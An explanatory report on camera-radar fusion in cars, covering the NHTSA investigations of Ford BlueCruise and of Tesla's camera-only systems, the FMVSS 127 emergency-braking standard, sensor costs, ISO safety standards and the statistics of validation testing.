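Suppose that, among unlit vehicles stopped at night, a car's camera misses 20% and its radar software discards 50%. If these errors are independent, a car that brakes only when both sensors detect a vehicle will miss 60% of them.

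The NTSB didn't attribute either crash to this combination. The Honda's lights were probably on, and some of the Elantra's appear to have been on too. The Philadelphia crash is closer to the pattern, because the camera recognized no threat and the radar signal probably came too late and was given too little weight.

BlueCruise relies on the driver as a further check, but people also have trouble noticing a stopped vehicle at night, and they don't expect one on an empty motorway. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watching brief clips of driving scenes missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. Still, the NTSB concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to notice the hazard and start to avoid it, and the drivers ahead of them had swerved around it.

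### The federal investigation of BlueCruise

The road-safety regulator NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024. On 17 January 2025, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) lists four crashes with three deaths. The deaths occurred in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Two similar crashes involved other Ford models with a hands-on version of the system.

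NHTSA also reviewed 2,004 non-crash reports from Ford owners and other sources. It found a pattern of complaints that cruise control hadn't responded to a stopped or slow vehicle, so the driver or the emergency braking had to intervene. This suggests that the weakness is much more common than the crashes. Emergency braking sometimes made up for it, though the summary doesn't give the speeds.

NHTSA wrote that limits in detecting stationary vehicles at motorway speeds and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. This preliminary view goes further than the NTSB's formal findings on cause, which mention detection only for the San Antonio collision. NHTSA also puts the cruise-control cut-off at 62 mph, while the NTSB puts it at 65 mph.

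NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), a June letter to Ford, still listed four frontal collisions. The investigation appears to have remained open in early December 2026, with no related recall.

The count of crashes is probably too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB's investigators.

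The crashed cars had version 1.0 of BlueCruise. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that new Fords have version 1.4, which stays engaged for longer and drifts less within its lane. These improvements concern steering and comfort, so they don't show whether the car now brakes for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph.

### What braking tests cover

The 2022 Mach-E had done well in emergency braking tests by the three main rating organizations, the US government's New Car Assessment Program, IIHS and Euro NCAP. None of them tested it against a stationary vehicle at anything near motorway speed. The table compares the test speeds with the speed in the San Antonio crash, using the same half-second delay and braking rate as above.

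| Test or event with a stationary vehicle | Speed | Distance at which the car must be sure |
|---|---|---|
| US government and IIHS braking tests when Ford built the cars | 25 mph | 15 m |
| IIHS braking test since April 2025 | 43 mph | 36 m |
| Euro NCAP braking test | 50 mph | 46 m |
| Highest speed at which the new US standard requires the car to avoid contact | 62 mph | 69 m |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph | 96 m |

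A car can therefore get a perfect score in the current IIHS test by recognizing a stopped vehicle at less than 40% of the distance needed in San Antonio. Euro NCAP also tests what happens when the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals another, as may have happened in Philadelphia. But in that test the revealed vehicle is moving, and the test car travels at no more than 56 mph.

Independent results for current cars at motorway speed are scarce. The AAA night tests described earlier used pedestrians rather than stopped vehicles. Shepardson (2025) reported that the US government programme has postponed its tougher braking requirements from model year 2026 to 2027, after carmakers complained that NHTSA hadn't published some of the test procedures for its wider update.

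### What the US braking standard demands

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard, FMVSS 127, that will require automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to the NTSB, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, it must brake automatically, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow down. It must also brake for pedestrians at up to about 45 mph.

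These rules would have required the Ford in San Antonio to brake, but not to avoid hitting the Honda. The lack of a minimum speed reduction is a weakness, because a car that started braking 0.4 seconds before impact might comply and still hit the other vehicle at well over 60 mph. A system that can stop from 62 mph should usually do better than this at 75, because stopping from 62 requires it to recognize stopped vehicles from much further away than the Ford in Philadelphia did. At the Philadelphia work zone's 45 mph limit, the standard would have required the Ford to avoid the Elantra.

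Sources differ on what FMVSS 127 requires in darkness. The NTSB says the requirements for vehicles ahead also apply at night with low-beam headlights. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) mentions darkness only in connection with pedestrians. If the night tests use only pedestrians, a car could pass without having to detect a stopped vehicle in the dark.

The standard also has two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate on the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked vehicles. It must not brake hard by itself in either. These are sensible choices, since metal plates have triggered false braking on real roads. But neither test includes a bridge or an overhead sign, which were a reason for Ford to ignore radar returns from stationary objects. A few successful runs also can't show how rare false braking is.

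The deadline is now in doubt. Carmakers object to the standard's cost and asked NHTSA to reconsider it. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records that the agency made small corrections in November 2024 and rejected their other requests. The industry's main association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025, as Harris and colleagues report.

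In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, which would move the deadline for most carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032, according to the Taiwanese news report *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規* (林, 2026). The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal is officially published. The original dates stand until NHTSA adopts the change.

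The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). 林 adds that carmakers had technical difficulties when testing 2025 models, but gives no scores. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposed the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), calling it unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

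## What happened when Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors

The Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia had both cameras and radar. Tesla had decided almost three years earlier that its cars would be safer without radar, and it later removed their ultrasonic sensors too. NHTSA has since investigated Teslas for false braking, crashes in poor visibility and collisions in car parks. NHTSA's documents are the best public record of what happened after the sensors were removed, though none of them compares similar cars with and without those sensors.

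### What Tesla removed, and when

Tesla stopped fitting radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. Tesla says on its support page that it dropped radar from the Model 3 and Model Y that year and from the Model S and Model X in 2022. Older cars kept the hardware but stopped using it. Crider, in *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 &Ys*, reports that a software update began switching these cars to cameras alone in August 2022.

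In October 2022, Tesla also stopped fitting the 12 ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers of new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot*. Tesla planned to remove them from the Model S and Model X in 2023.

At first the cameras couldn't do everything the sensors had done. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 mph on cars without radar until May 2022 (Electrek, 2022). Tesla North's *Tesla to Ditch Ultrasonic Sensors in New Cars* (2022) lists four functions that Tesla temporarily limited or switched off in cars without ultrasonic sensors: the warning of nearby objects at under 5 mph, automatic parking, and two versions of Summon, which moves the car by phone app. Tesla promised to restore them by software update once they worked as well as in the older cars.

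### Tesla's reasons and the replies to them

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because they can contradict the cameras. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati. But when two sensors disagree about whether a truck is ahead, one of them is wrong. If the camera is wrong, removing the radar leaves the error in place and removes the only sign of it.

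Musk added that such conflicts are why Waymo's driverless taxis can't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

Tesla's second reason was the quality of the radar. Musk wrote that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning useful information relative to random error, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Adding a sensor can have this effect if the software gives a poor measurement too much weight. In the earlier matching example, correctly weighting the two measurements of sideways position gives a combined standard deviation of 0.29 metres, slightly better than the camera's 0.3, while a plain average gives 0.76 metres. Musk's complaint is therefore plausible for a particular radar and particular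 software, but it doesn't mean that radar must make a car's estimates worse.

In private messages that Electrek published, Musk wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk didn't respond to that point. Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar (Electrek, 2025). Whatever was available in 2021, suppliers now have contracts to put imaging radar in production cars, which weakens his reason for leaving radar out.

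The third reason is that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and enough training should suffice. Tesla has far more driving data than any one person. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, lists a post in which Tesla said its cars worldwide cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. Tesla concluded that its software can react safely to any strange situation. More data should help a network recognize an unusual truck, but it can't restore detail that glare or fog has removed from the image.

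In August 2026, Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone in driverless cars meant to be much safer than human drivers. He said weak sensing makes the safety of such cars stop improving too early. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* quotes him as accepting that cameras alone are reasonable for a driver-assistance product, or for a car that only needs to drive about as well as a person. He described cameras, lidar and radar as complementary and noted that a leaf or branch can block a camera.

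Dolgov's concession applies to the Teslas people drive today, but not to the driverless taxis Tesla also wants to run. In *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Miller contrasts these camera-only taxis with Waymo's, which carry a spinning lidar on the roof and radars in the bumpers and side panels. Mathews (2025) reported in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard engineering at Waymo, also defended lidar and radar as important to safety "under all conditions". Uber's chief executive told an interviewer that all of Uber's self-driving partners combine cameras, radar and lidar. He thought this was right but said he could be proven wrong.

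All of these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Neither Tesla nor Waymo appears to have published a test of the same car with and without radar. Such a test would be much better evidence than either side's argument.

### False braking after the change

In February 2022, nine months after Tesla stopped fitting radar, NHTSA opened investigation PE22002 into false braking. It covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 incidents in Tesla's records. NHTSA's total after removing duplicates is 25,900, or about one for every 27 cars. NHTSA found no crashes.

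The complaints were about cruise control and the driver-assistance functions built on it. Automatic emergency braking works separately in these cars and sounds a warning when it brakes. Typically, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars didn't stop or leave their lanes.

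Following distance helps explain why nobody crashed. Suppose a car slows by 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, and the driver behind slows in the same way 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by 6.7 × 1.5, or 10 metres. At 70 mph, a driver who keeps a two-second gap is 63 metres behind and has plenty of room, but someone following 10 metres behind would hit the car.

Many owners who reported false braking described sunny roads with shadows on them. Shadows return no radar echo, so if they caused the braking, these were camera errors that radar can help reject. Radar can also cause false braking, for example at bridges and metal plates. Removing it should have prevented some false braking while making camera errors harder to catch, and the net effect depends on how often each trigger occurs.

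The timing of the complaints offers some evidence that removing radar mattered. NHTSA noticed a rise in complaints starting in November 2021. It had 99 by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022. It also found that Tesla's complaint and field data partly aligned with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. The document doesn't specify how closely they aligned or give separate rates for cars with and without radar.

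Publicity could account for part of the rise in complaints. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a Tesla recall, news reports and the opening of the investigation. Tesla also changed the software along with the sensors, so faults in the new camera software could have produced the same pattern even if radar had done little to prevent false braking.

The later fall is just as hard to interpret. Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. If these are all complaints to the agency, about 800 of the 1,182 arrived between mid-February 2022 and the end of 2023. Many of those may describe braking from before the updates. Some owners may also have sold their cars or stopped reporting a fault they had got used to.

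Even so, the decline is large enough to suggest that a camera-only car doesn't have to brake falsely as often as these cars did in early 2022. The record isn't enough to tell whether the same cars would have done better with radar. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare cars built just before May 2021 with cars built just after, over the same months and on similar roads. The comparison would work best with data from before August 2022, when Tesla began switching the older cars to cameras alone.

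The count also leaves out any increase in missed detections that the improvement may have caused. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to give the effect of each on missed detections.

NHTSA closed the investigation because it had found little danger to drivers, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect in the cars.

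### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

A second investigation covers missed detections by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which needs constant supervision by the driver despite its name. NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reports of crashes in poor visibility.

NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, with a second document of the same title. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and is examining six more incidents that may be related.

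In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Radar would probably have helped in some of these cases, because it works in glare, fog and dust and easily detects a moving vehicle ahead. But NHTSA doesn't say whether the vehicles ahead were moving. If they were stopped, a radar system might have discarded their echoes, as may have happened in Philadelphia.

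The true number of crashes among the 3.2 million cars is probably higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Nobody has published a crash rate for FSD in fog or glare, or one for similar cars with radar, so we can't tell from these crashes how much the missing radar raised the risk.

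### How a camera-only car notices that it can't see

NHTSA's investigation concentrates on degradation detection, the software that detects when a sensor's view is too impaired and warns the driver. Tesla developed its system in 2021, when it began removing radar. The July letter names two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. NHTSA asked for their training images, error counts and thresholds, which suggests that both are classifiers that score how impaired the view is and act when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold would make alerts come earlier but would also produce more needless ones, which drivers might learn to ignore.

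It is also difficult to tell from a camera image alone that the camera has missed something. Fog can hide a truck and leave what looks like an empty grey road, with nothing in the image to show that an object is missing. If radar were still tracking the truck, the software would have a reason to distrust the image. This check works only while the radar is receiving an echo, and stray returns could cause false alerts. A car with only cameras has to detect the problem from the images themselves.

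Drivers need to be warned of poor visibility early enough to brake. NHTSA asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognize poor visibility after it first comes into view, how soon the system then alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. At 70 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs an alert at least 117 metres, or 3.7 seconds, before reaching a stopped vehicle. An alert one second before impact would come too late for this driver to begin braking.

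In dense fog, an alert that comes when the vehicle ahead first becomes visible is too late at that speed. If the camera and the driver can both see only 60 metres, an attentive driver can stop in time only from about 45 mph or less. The car therefore has to detect the fog and slow down before anything appears. Because fog impairs the driver's view as well as the camera's, the driver is also less able to catch what the camera misses.

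Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have prevented the crash only if the driver had responded in time. Nine cases are also too few for a reliable estimate, and the result is consistent with the update affecting anywhere from about 7% to 70% of such crashes. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concerns covered the system both before and after the change.

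In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminated the loss of camera performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. That could recover some detail in a bright scene, but it would help less in fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, and its view on whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

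In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver looking away from the screen would be more likely to miss a silent alert. NHTSA asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it had studied how they affected drivers' ability to respond.

### The document called "Radar Saves Us"

During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, NHTSA asked for everything connected with the document, including internal messages, supporting reports and test records. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

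Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches things that cameras miss. It is guessing from the title, because the contents aren't public. Even with a list of crashes that radar had prevented, judging Tesla's decision would also require knowing how often radar had made the same cars brake unnecessarily.

Two other requests in the letter could produce more direct evidence. NHTSA asked for any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before or after it moved to cameras alone, and for comparisons between versions. It also asked how far away each sensor that FSD has used since 2020 can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. A full answer should therefore include radar.

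In the letter, NHTSA also listed 15 public statements promoting FSD and asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. They include a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk saying that it can operate in all conditions. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take over when fog appears.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and that the agency extended the deadline for those to 23 September. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. No reply or outcome appears to be public, and the investigation appears to have still been open in early December 2026. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full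 self-driving’ mode*, if NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, the agency would convene a panel to decide whether to force one.

### Collisions at parking speed

Ultrasonic sensors mattered mostly for parking. Tesla's Actually Smart Summon also works in car parks, where it lets someone call the car to them with a phone app. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes investigation PE24033, which ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 2,585,000 cars. NHTSA counted 97 crashes and no injuries. Owners had used the function millions of times, and well under 1% of sessions led to an incident.

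The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars or short bollards, typically early in a session. The person using the phone app is supposed to supervise the car, but the app didn't show a full view around it. In two crashes, snow covered some or all of the forward-facing cameras. The software didn't detect the blockage, and the cars drove into parked vehicles. Neither user stopped the car, although the app showed the obstructed view.

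Tesla released six updates in 2025. Four improved the detection of blocked cameras, including those covered by snow or condensation. The other two improved the car's response to gates and its detection of objects. NHTSA closed the investigation because incidents were rare and minor.

The investigation covered model years 2016 to 2025, including cars built before and after Tesla removed ultrasonic sensors, so the 97 crashes shouldn't all be attributed to missing sensors. NHTSA doesn't say how many cars with and without the sensors it covered, how many of each crashed, or whether Summon uses the sensors on cars that have them.

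A fair comparison would need the number of trips in each group as well as the number of crashes. If cars without the sensors had 60 of the 97 crashes (62%) but made 70% of the trips, they would have crashed less often per trip than cars with the sensors. Tesla could probably work out the number of trips from its records.

The sensors might have helped more with some obstacles than with others. The side of a parked car is large and close, so it should return a strong echo to any sensor facing it. A short bollard is a weaker target and may stand below the beam or between two sensors. The arm of a parking gate is thin and often higher than the bumper, so ultrasonic sensors would probably have missed many of the gates these cars hit.

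## What it costs to rely on fusion for safety

A carmaker that uses radar and ultrasonic sensors has to buy them, wire them, align them, keep them clean, and write and test software for the ways they can fail. Tesla avoided these expenses by leaving the sensors out. If a carmaker also relies on the cross-check for safety, it has to show that the sensors rarely fail together, which is harder than building the system.

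### Sensors and software

The cost estimate for FMVSS 127, the US emergency braking standard, gives a rough price for adding a radar. When NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024, it put the total cost at $354 million a year in 2020 dollars. That includes $282 million for software upgrades to all new light vehicles and $72 million to add a radar to the 5% that need a second sensor. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gives the total as around $23 per vehicle, which implies about 15.4 million vehicles a year. At that volume, the software costs about $18 per vehicle and each added radar about $93.

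The total is low because NHTSA counted only the cost of improving automatic emergency braking, which about 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 already had in some form. The agency first assumed better software would be enough, but added the cost of the radars after commenters said some vehicles would need new hardware.

Carmakers expect to pay far more. Their main US association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, surveyed its members and reported costs of $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register in November 2024 that the upper figure included lidar and head-up displays, which the standard doesn't require. Volkswagen argued that existing vacuum brakes couldn't meet the standard and that cars might need infrared cameras to detect pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA answered that current brakes were good enough and that the car it thought could meet the requirements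 cost less than the market average.

The Alliance also disputed the 5% figure, so NHTSA pointed to a second calculation in which half of all new vehicles need a radar added. At $93 each, the radars would then cost about $720 million a year and the whole standard about $1 billion. NHTSA values the benefits, from 362 fewer deaths and 24,321 fewer injuries a year, at $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion, which is still several times what the standard would cost.

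Older figures cover whole systems. USDOT, the US transport department, lists a 2011 price of $334 for a system that braked for stationary vehicles at closing speeds up to 40 mph. For heavy trucks, *Research and Testing to Accelerate Voluntary Adoption of Automatic Emergency Braking* (Grove, Camden and colleagues, 2020) assumed $2,500 per truck and estimated up to $5,000 with other safety systems integrated. For comparison, NHTSA took vehicles apart to price their components and found that all the technology linked to federal safety standards added an average of $2,428 to a 2019 passenger car.

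### Calibration, repairs and cleaning

In the factory, the carmaker has to measure where each sensor points, usually by aiming it at targets in known positions. A repair shop may have to repeat this after replacing a windscreen, removing a bumper or adjusting the suspension.

In 2018, the motoring association AAA estimated replacement costs of $900 to $1,300 for a front radar, $850 to $1,900 for a front camera (excluding the windscreen), and $500 to $1,300 for ultrasonic parking sensors. A radar that adds $93 to the cost of a new car can therefore cost around ten times as much to replace. If one car in 20 needed a $1,100 radar replacement during its life, repairs would add an average of $55 per car, more than half the radar's original cost.

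Missing a calibration can be worse than paying for an expensive one, because the car may still seem to work while its radar misplaces distant vehicles. Software that re-estimates the radar's angle while driving can reduce this risk, but the carmaker has to develop and test it too.

Sensors also need a clear view. The wipers clean the windscreen in front of the camera, but a radar in the bumper may need a heated cover, and cameras elsewhere on the car may need washer jets. But water disturbs a radar beam more than ice does, so a heater that melts the ice without clearing the water could briefly make the radar's view worse.

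The software has to handle combinations of these problems. If the camera and radar can each be working, degraded or failed, there are nine combinations. Adding ultrasonic sensors makes 27. Many will need the same response, but engineers still have to decide what the car does in each and test it.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, covers hazards from faults such as a broken chip or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the driver could control it. Ratings range from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest.

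Meeting a level D requirement with a single system is expensive. The standard lets engineers split the requirement between two channels, each meeting level B, for example, if either channel alone can satisfy it. They must also show that the channels are sufficiently independent, so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the other and no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, disables both.

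Whether a camera and a radar are redundant depends on the requirement. If a car brakes only when both report an obstacle, they are redundant for preventing false braking, because either sensor can prevent it by not reporting an obstacle. But they aren't redundant for braking when there is a real obstacle, because the car needs both sensors to work. A carmaker therefore can't claim redundancy for both requirements just because the car has two sensors.

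ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality. There may be no fault in a camera that classifies a poster as a person, or in radar software designed to discard the echo of a stopped car. Most of the errors in the earlier sections are of this kind, including the detection limits that Ford described to the NTSB.

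Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could make the system behave dangerously, then improve the system, restrict where it operates, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet, which is one reason they drive so many test hours. The standard has no equivalent of the rule that splits one level D requirement into two level B ones. A carmaker that has shown its camera and radar to be electrically independent still has to show that darkness, rain or an odd-looking truck won't defeat both.

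### How many hours of testing it takes

If dangerous errors occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, engineers need enough error-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

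Showing that errors occur no more than once in 10⁸ hours takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours of driving without an error. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need about 34 years. A single error would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours, and a major software change could mean starting again. ISO 26262 uses the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures at level D. Applying it to perception errors is a choice, but any target near it would also require very long testing.

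Two independent channels would require far less testing. If each fails in one hour out of 10⁴, both fail in the same hour once in 10⁸ hours. Showing a rate of one in 10⁴ takes about 3 × 10⁴ hours per channel, and the same cars can test both at once. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would finish in 38 days.

Mobileye uses this argument for its two separate systems, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. It says separating them cuts the driving needed for validation to roughly the square root of what a single fused system needs. Its researchers had published a formal version in 2017 that requires the systems' errors to be only approximately independent. If each system errs with probability $p$, the probability that both err together can be $c\,p^2$, where $c$ is a modest constant.

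### Why independence is hard to show

Keeping $c$ low is difficult. If each channel has an error rate of one in 10,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint errors about 100 times as frequent as they would be if the channels' errors were independent. To keep joint errors within twice the independent rate, no more than about one in 10,000 of a channel's errors can come from a cause that also makes the other channel err.

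Many shared causes can make both channels fail together. Heavy rain can impair camera, lidar and radar at the same time. If both channels use the same map and it omits a new road layout, both may place an obstacle in the wrong lane. Shared training labels are easier to overlook. If annotators label objects on camera images and engineers also use those labels to train the lidar network, both channels may miss objects that the annotators consistently missed. The failure of a shared computer or power supply can also stop both channels at once.

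Mobileye's researchers partly addressed the weather problem by pointing out that fog may make a camera miss an object but cause a lidar to detect one that isn't there, so the two sensors don't make the same mistake. The car still needs a rule for choosing between their contradictory reports.

Thirty thousand hours of test driving can't show whether the two channels fail independently. A channel that makes one error per 10⁴ hours would make about three errors in that time, too few to tell whether one error in 10,000 has a shared cause. Measuring the joint rate directly would still take 3 × 10⁸ hours. The two-channel argument therefore replaces most of the driving with an engineering argument that the channels are independent, and the result is only as reliable as that argument. Engineers can strengthen it by testing in rain, fog and darkness, where a shared cause would show up sooner, and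 by using separate labels, maps and computers for each channel.

How long an error lasts also matters. If the channels fail at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and the failures last $t_1$ and $t_2$ hours, both are down together at a rate of about

$$\lambda_{\text{both}}\approx\lambda_1\lambda_2\,(t_1+t_2)$$

With rates of 10⁻⁴ per hour and errors that last ten seconds, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, well below the target of 10⁻⁸. But if a knocked radar goes unnoticed for 100 hours, the rate rises to 10⁻⁶, 100 times the target. Detecting a degraded sensor quickly can therefore improve safety as much as using a better sensor.

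Even fully independent channels don't reduce false braking if the car brakes when either one reports an obstacle. If each channel falsely detects an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the car would brake falsely about once in 5,000 hours. A million such cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would together brake falsely about 60,000 times a year.

### Recalls and investigations for false braking

Cars with radar have also braked when they shouldn't. In 2015 Toyota recalled about 31,000 Avalon and Lexus ES cars in the United States because the radar could misidentify a steel joint or plate in the road as an obstacle. Honda recalled Acura models the same year because metal fences or guard rails could trigger the brakes.

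NHTSA said in August 2024 that it had opened 12 investigations into automatic emergency braking since 2014, seven of which were still open (Boigon, 2024, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*). There had also been 28 recalls involving forward collision avoidance. Some of these investigations and recalls may concern brakes that failed to act, and NHTSA didn't say how many of the cars had radar. The largest investigation that Boigon's article points to covered 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords with both a camera and a radar, and involved 50 reported injuries.

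Complaints alone rarely show what went wrong. NHTSA closed a 15-month investigation involving 69 complaints, but its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) doesn't give the cause of the braking or the reason for closing the investigation.

In their master's thesis at Volvo Buses, *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang (2026) examined vehicle recordings of 123 automatic braking events on city buses with a camera and a radar. They classed an event as false if the driver didn't brake within 1.2 seconds or if the time to collision was above a limit. That limit was 1.4 seconds or, at higher speeds, the time to collision at which braking at 3 metres per second squared would just stop the bus in time.

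By this rule, 63 of the 123 events were false, or 51%. But only 21 events, or 17% of the total, met both conditions, while 21 met only the first and 21 met only the second. The second condition is weak evidence on its own, because a driver may see that the bus is already braking and let it finish. The true share is therefore uncertain, though even 17% would be high for a bus, because hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. The 123 events also can't give a rate per hour or kilometre without the distance the buses covered.

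### Whether the US standard will cause more false braking

Carmakers warned in 2024 that FMVSS 127 would make false braking more common. Boigon lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the Alliance and the supplier Bosch among the critics. They objected mainly to the requirement to avoid contact at up to 62 mph. At higher speeds, a car has to start braking when the obstacle is further away and the sensors have less evidence. Honda and Bosch told NHTSA that the range of current sensors made it hard to both avoid contact and limit false braking.

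The companies also described cases where the sensors are right but braking turns out to be unnecessary. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course and avoid the collision without help. The Alliance added a simulation in which a car had to respond to a partly hidden pedestrian within 0.35 seconds, faster than a driver behind could react.

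NHTSA called these arguments "largely speculative", since none of the companies had provided data showing that false braking would increase. The simulation showed what could happen after false braking, but not how often it would occur. The agency had no such data either, and assumed in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same as in current cars. It also wrote that false braking wouldn't occur in well-designed systems, and named sufficient redundancy as one way to prevent it.

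That last point is too optimistic, because requiring sensors to agree also makes the car miss more obstacles, which the standard penalizes.

Still, false braking would have to become very common to outweigh the benefits. NHTSA's lower estimate of the net benefit is $5.8 billion a year, or about $380 per vehicle. If an average crash caused by false braking cost society $50,000, the standard would have to cause about one extra crash per 130 vehicles over their lifetimes to cancel that benefit. NHTSA found no crashes from the false braking it investigated in Teslas, though that braking was milder than an emergency stop.

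As a compromise, Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h in the tests, so that cars could wait slightly longer before braking. NHTSA calculated that for pedestrians alone, this would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious ones and one more death a year. The agency rejected both this proposal and a request to let drivers switch the system off. Volkswagen had reported that of more than 30,000 cars in Europe with such a switch, only 0.2% had their braking system turned off more than ten times. This suggests that false braking seldom annoyed those drivers enough to make them give up the system, though Europe has different rules.

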